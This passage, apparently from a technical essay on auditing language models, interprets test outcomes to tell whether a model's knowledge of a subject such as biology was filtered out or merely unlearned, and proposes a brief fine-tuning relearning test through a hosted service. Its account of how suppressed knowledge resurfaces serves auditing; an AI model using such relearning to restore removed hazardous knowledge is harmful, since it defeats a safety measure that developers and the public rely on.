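| Target or neighbouring examples help much more than unrelated ones, and the written explanations hold up | The model probably has knowledge of the subject, but the cause of its low starting score remains open |
| Flat curve, good general ability, many failures on open-book target questions | Somebody probably trained the model against the subject, but whether it ever learned it is undetermined |
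| Flat curve, good general ability, normal open-book results | Undetermined, since filtering and careful unlearning both fit |
| Nearly every answer is the same letter, or general ability is poor | Undetermined, since the test could not work |

The first verdict is less certain for a very capable model, which may have worked out the answers from the examples. The third verdict will probably be common, and it will disappoint a developer that did filter its data. But an evaluator who calls such a model "filtered" would also give that label to an unlearned model with a flat curve and repaired reading ability. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* concludes that a worthwhile certificate "must be able to answer 'uncertified'". Even with a retrained model for comparison, its revised audit issued certificates in only a third of the settings and abstained in the rest.

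An evaluator whose result is inconclusive can ask for more access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights, and Hu and colleagues note that this would be enough for their relearning attack. Fine-tuning for about a hundred steps on ordinary web text would be a far better test than any number of solved questions, provided that the service doesn't add safety training. If biology scores jump while general knowledge scores stay the same, the model almost certainly learned the biology before.
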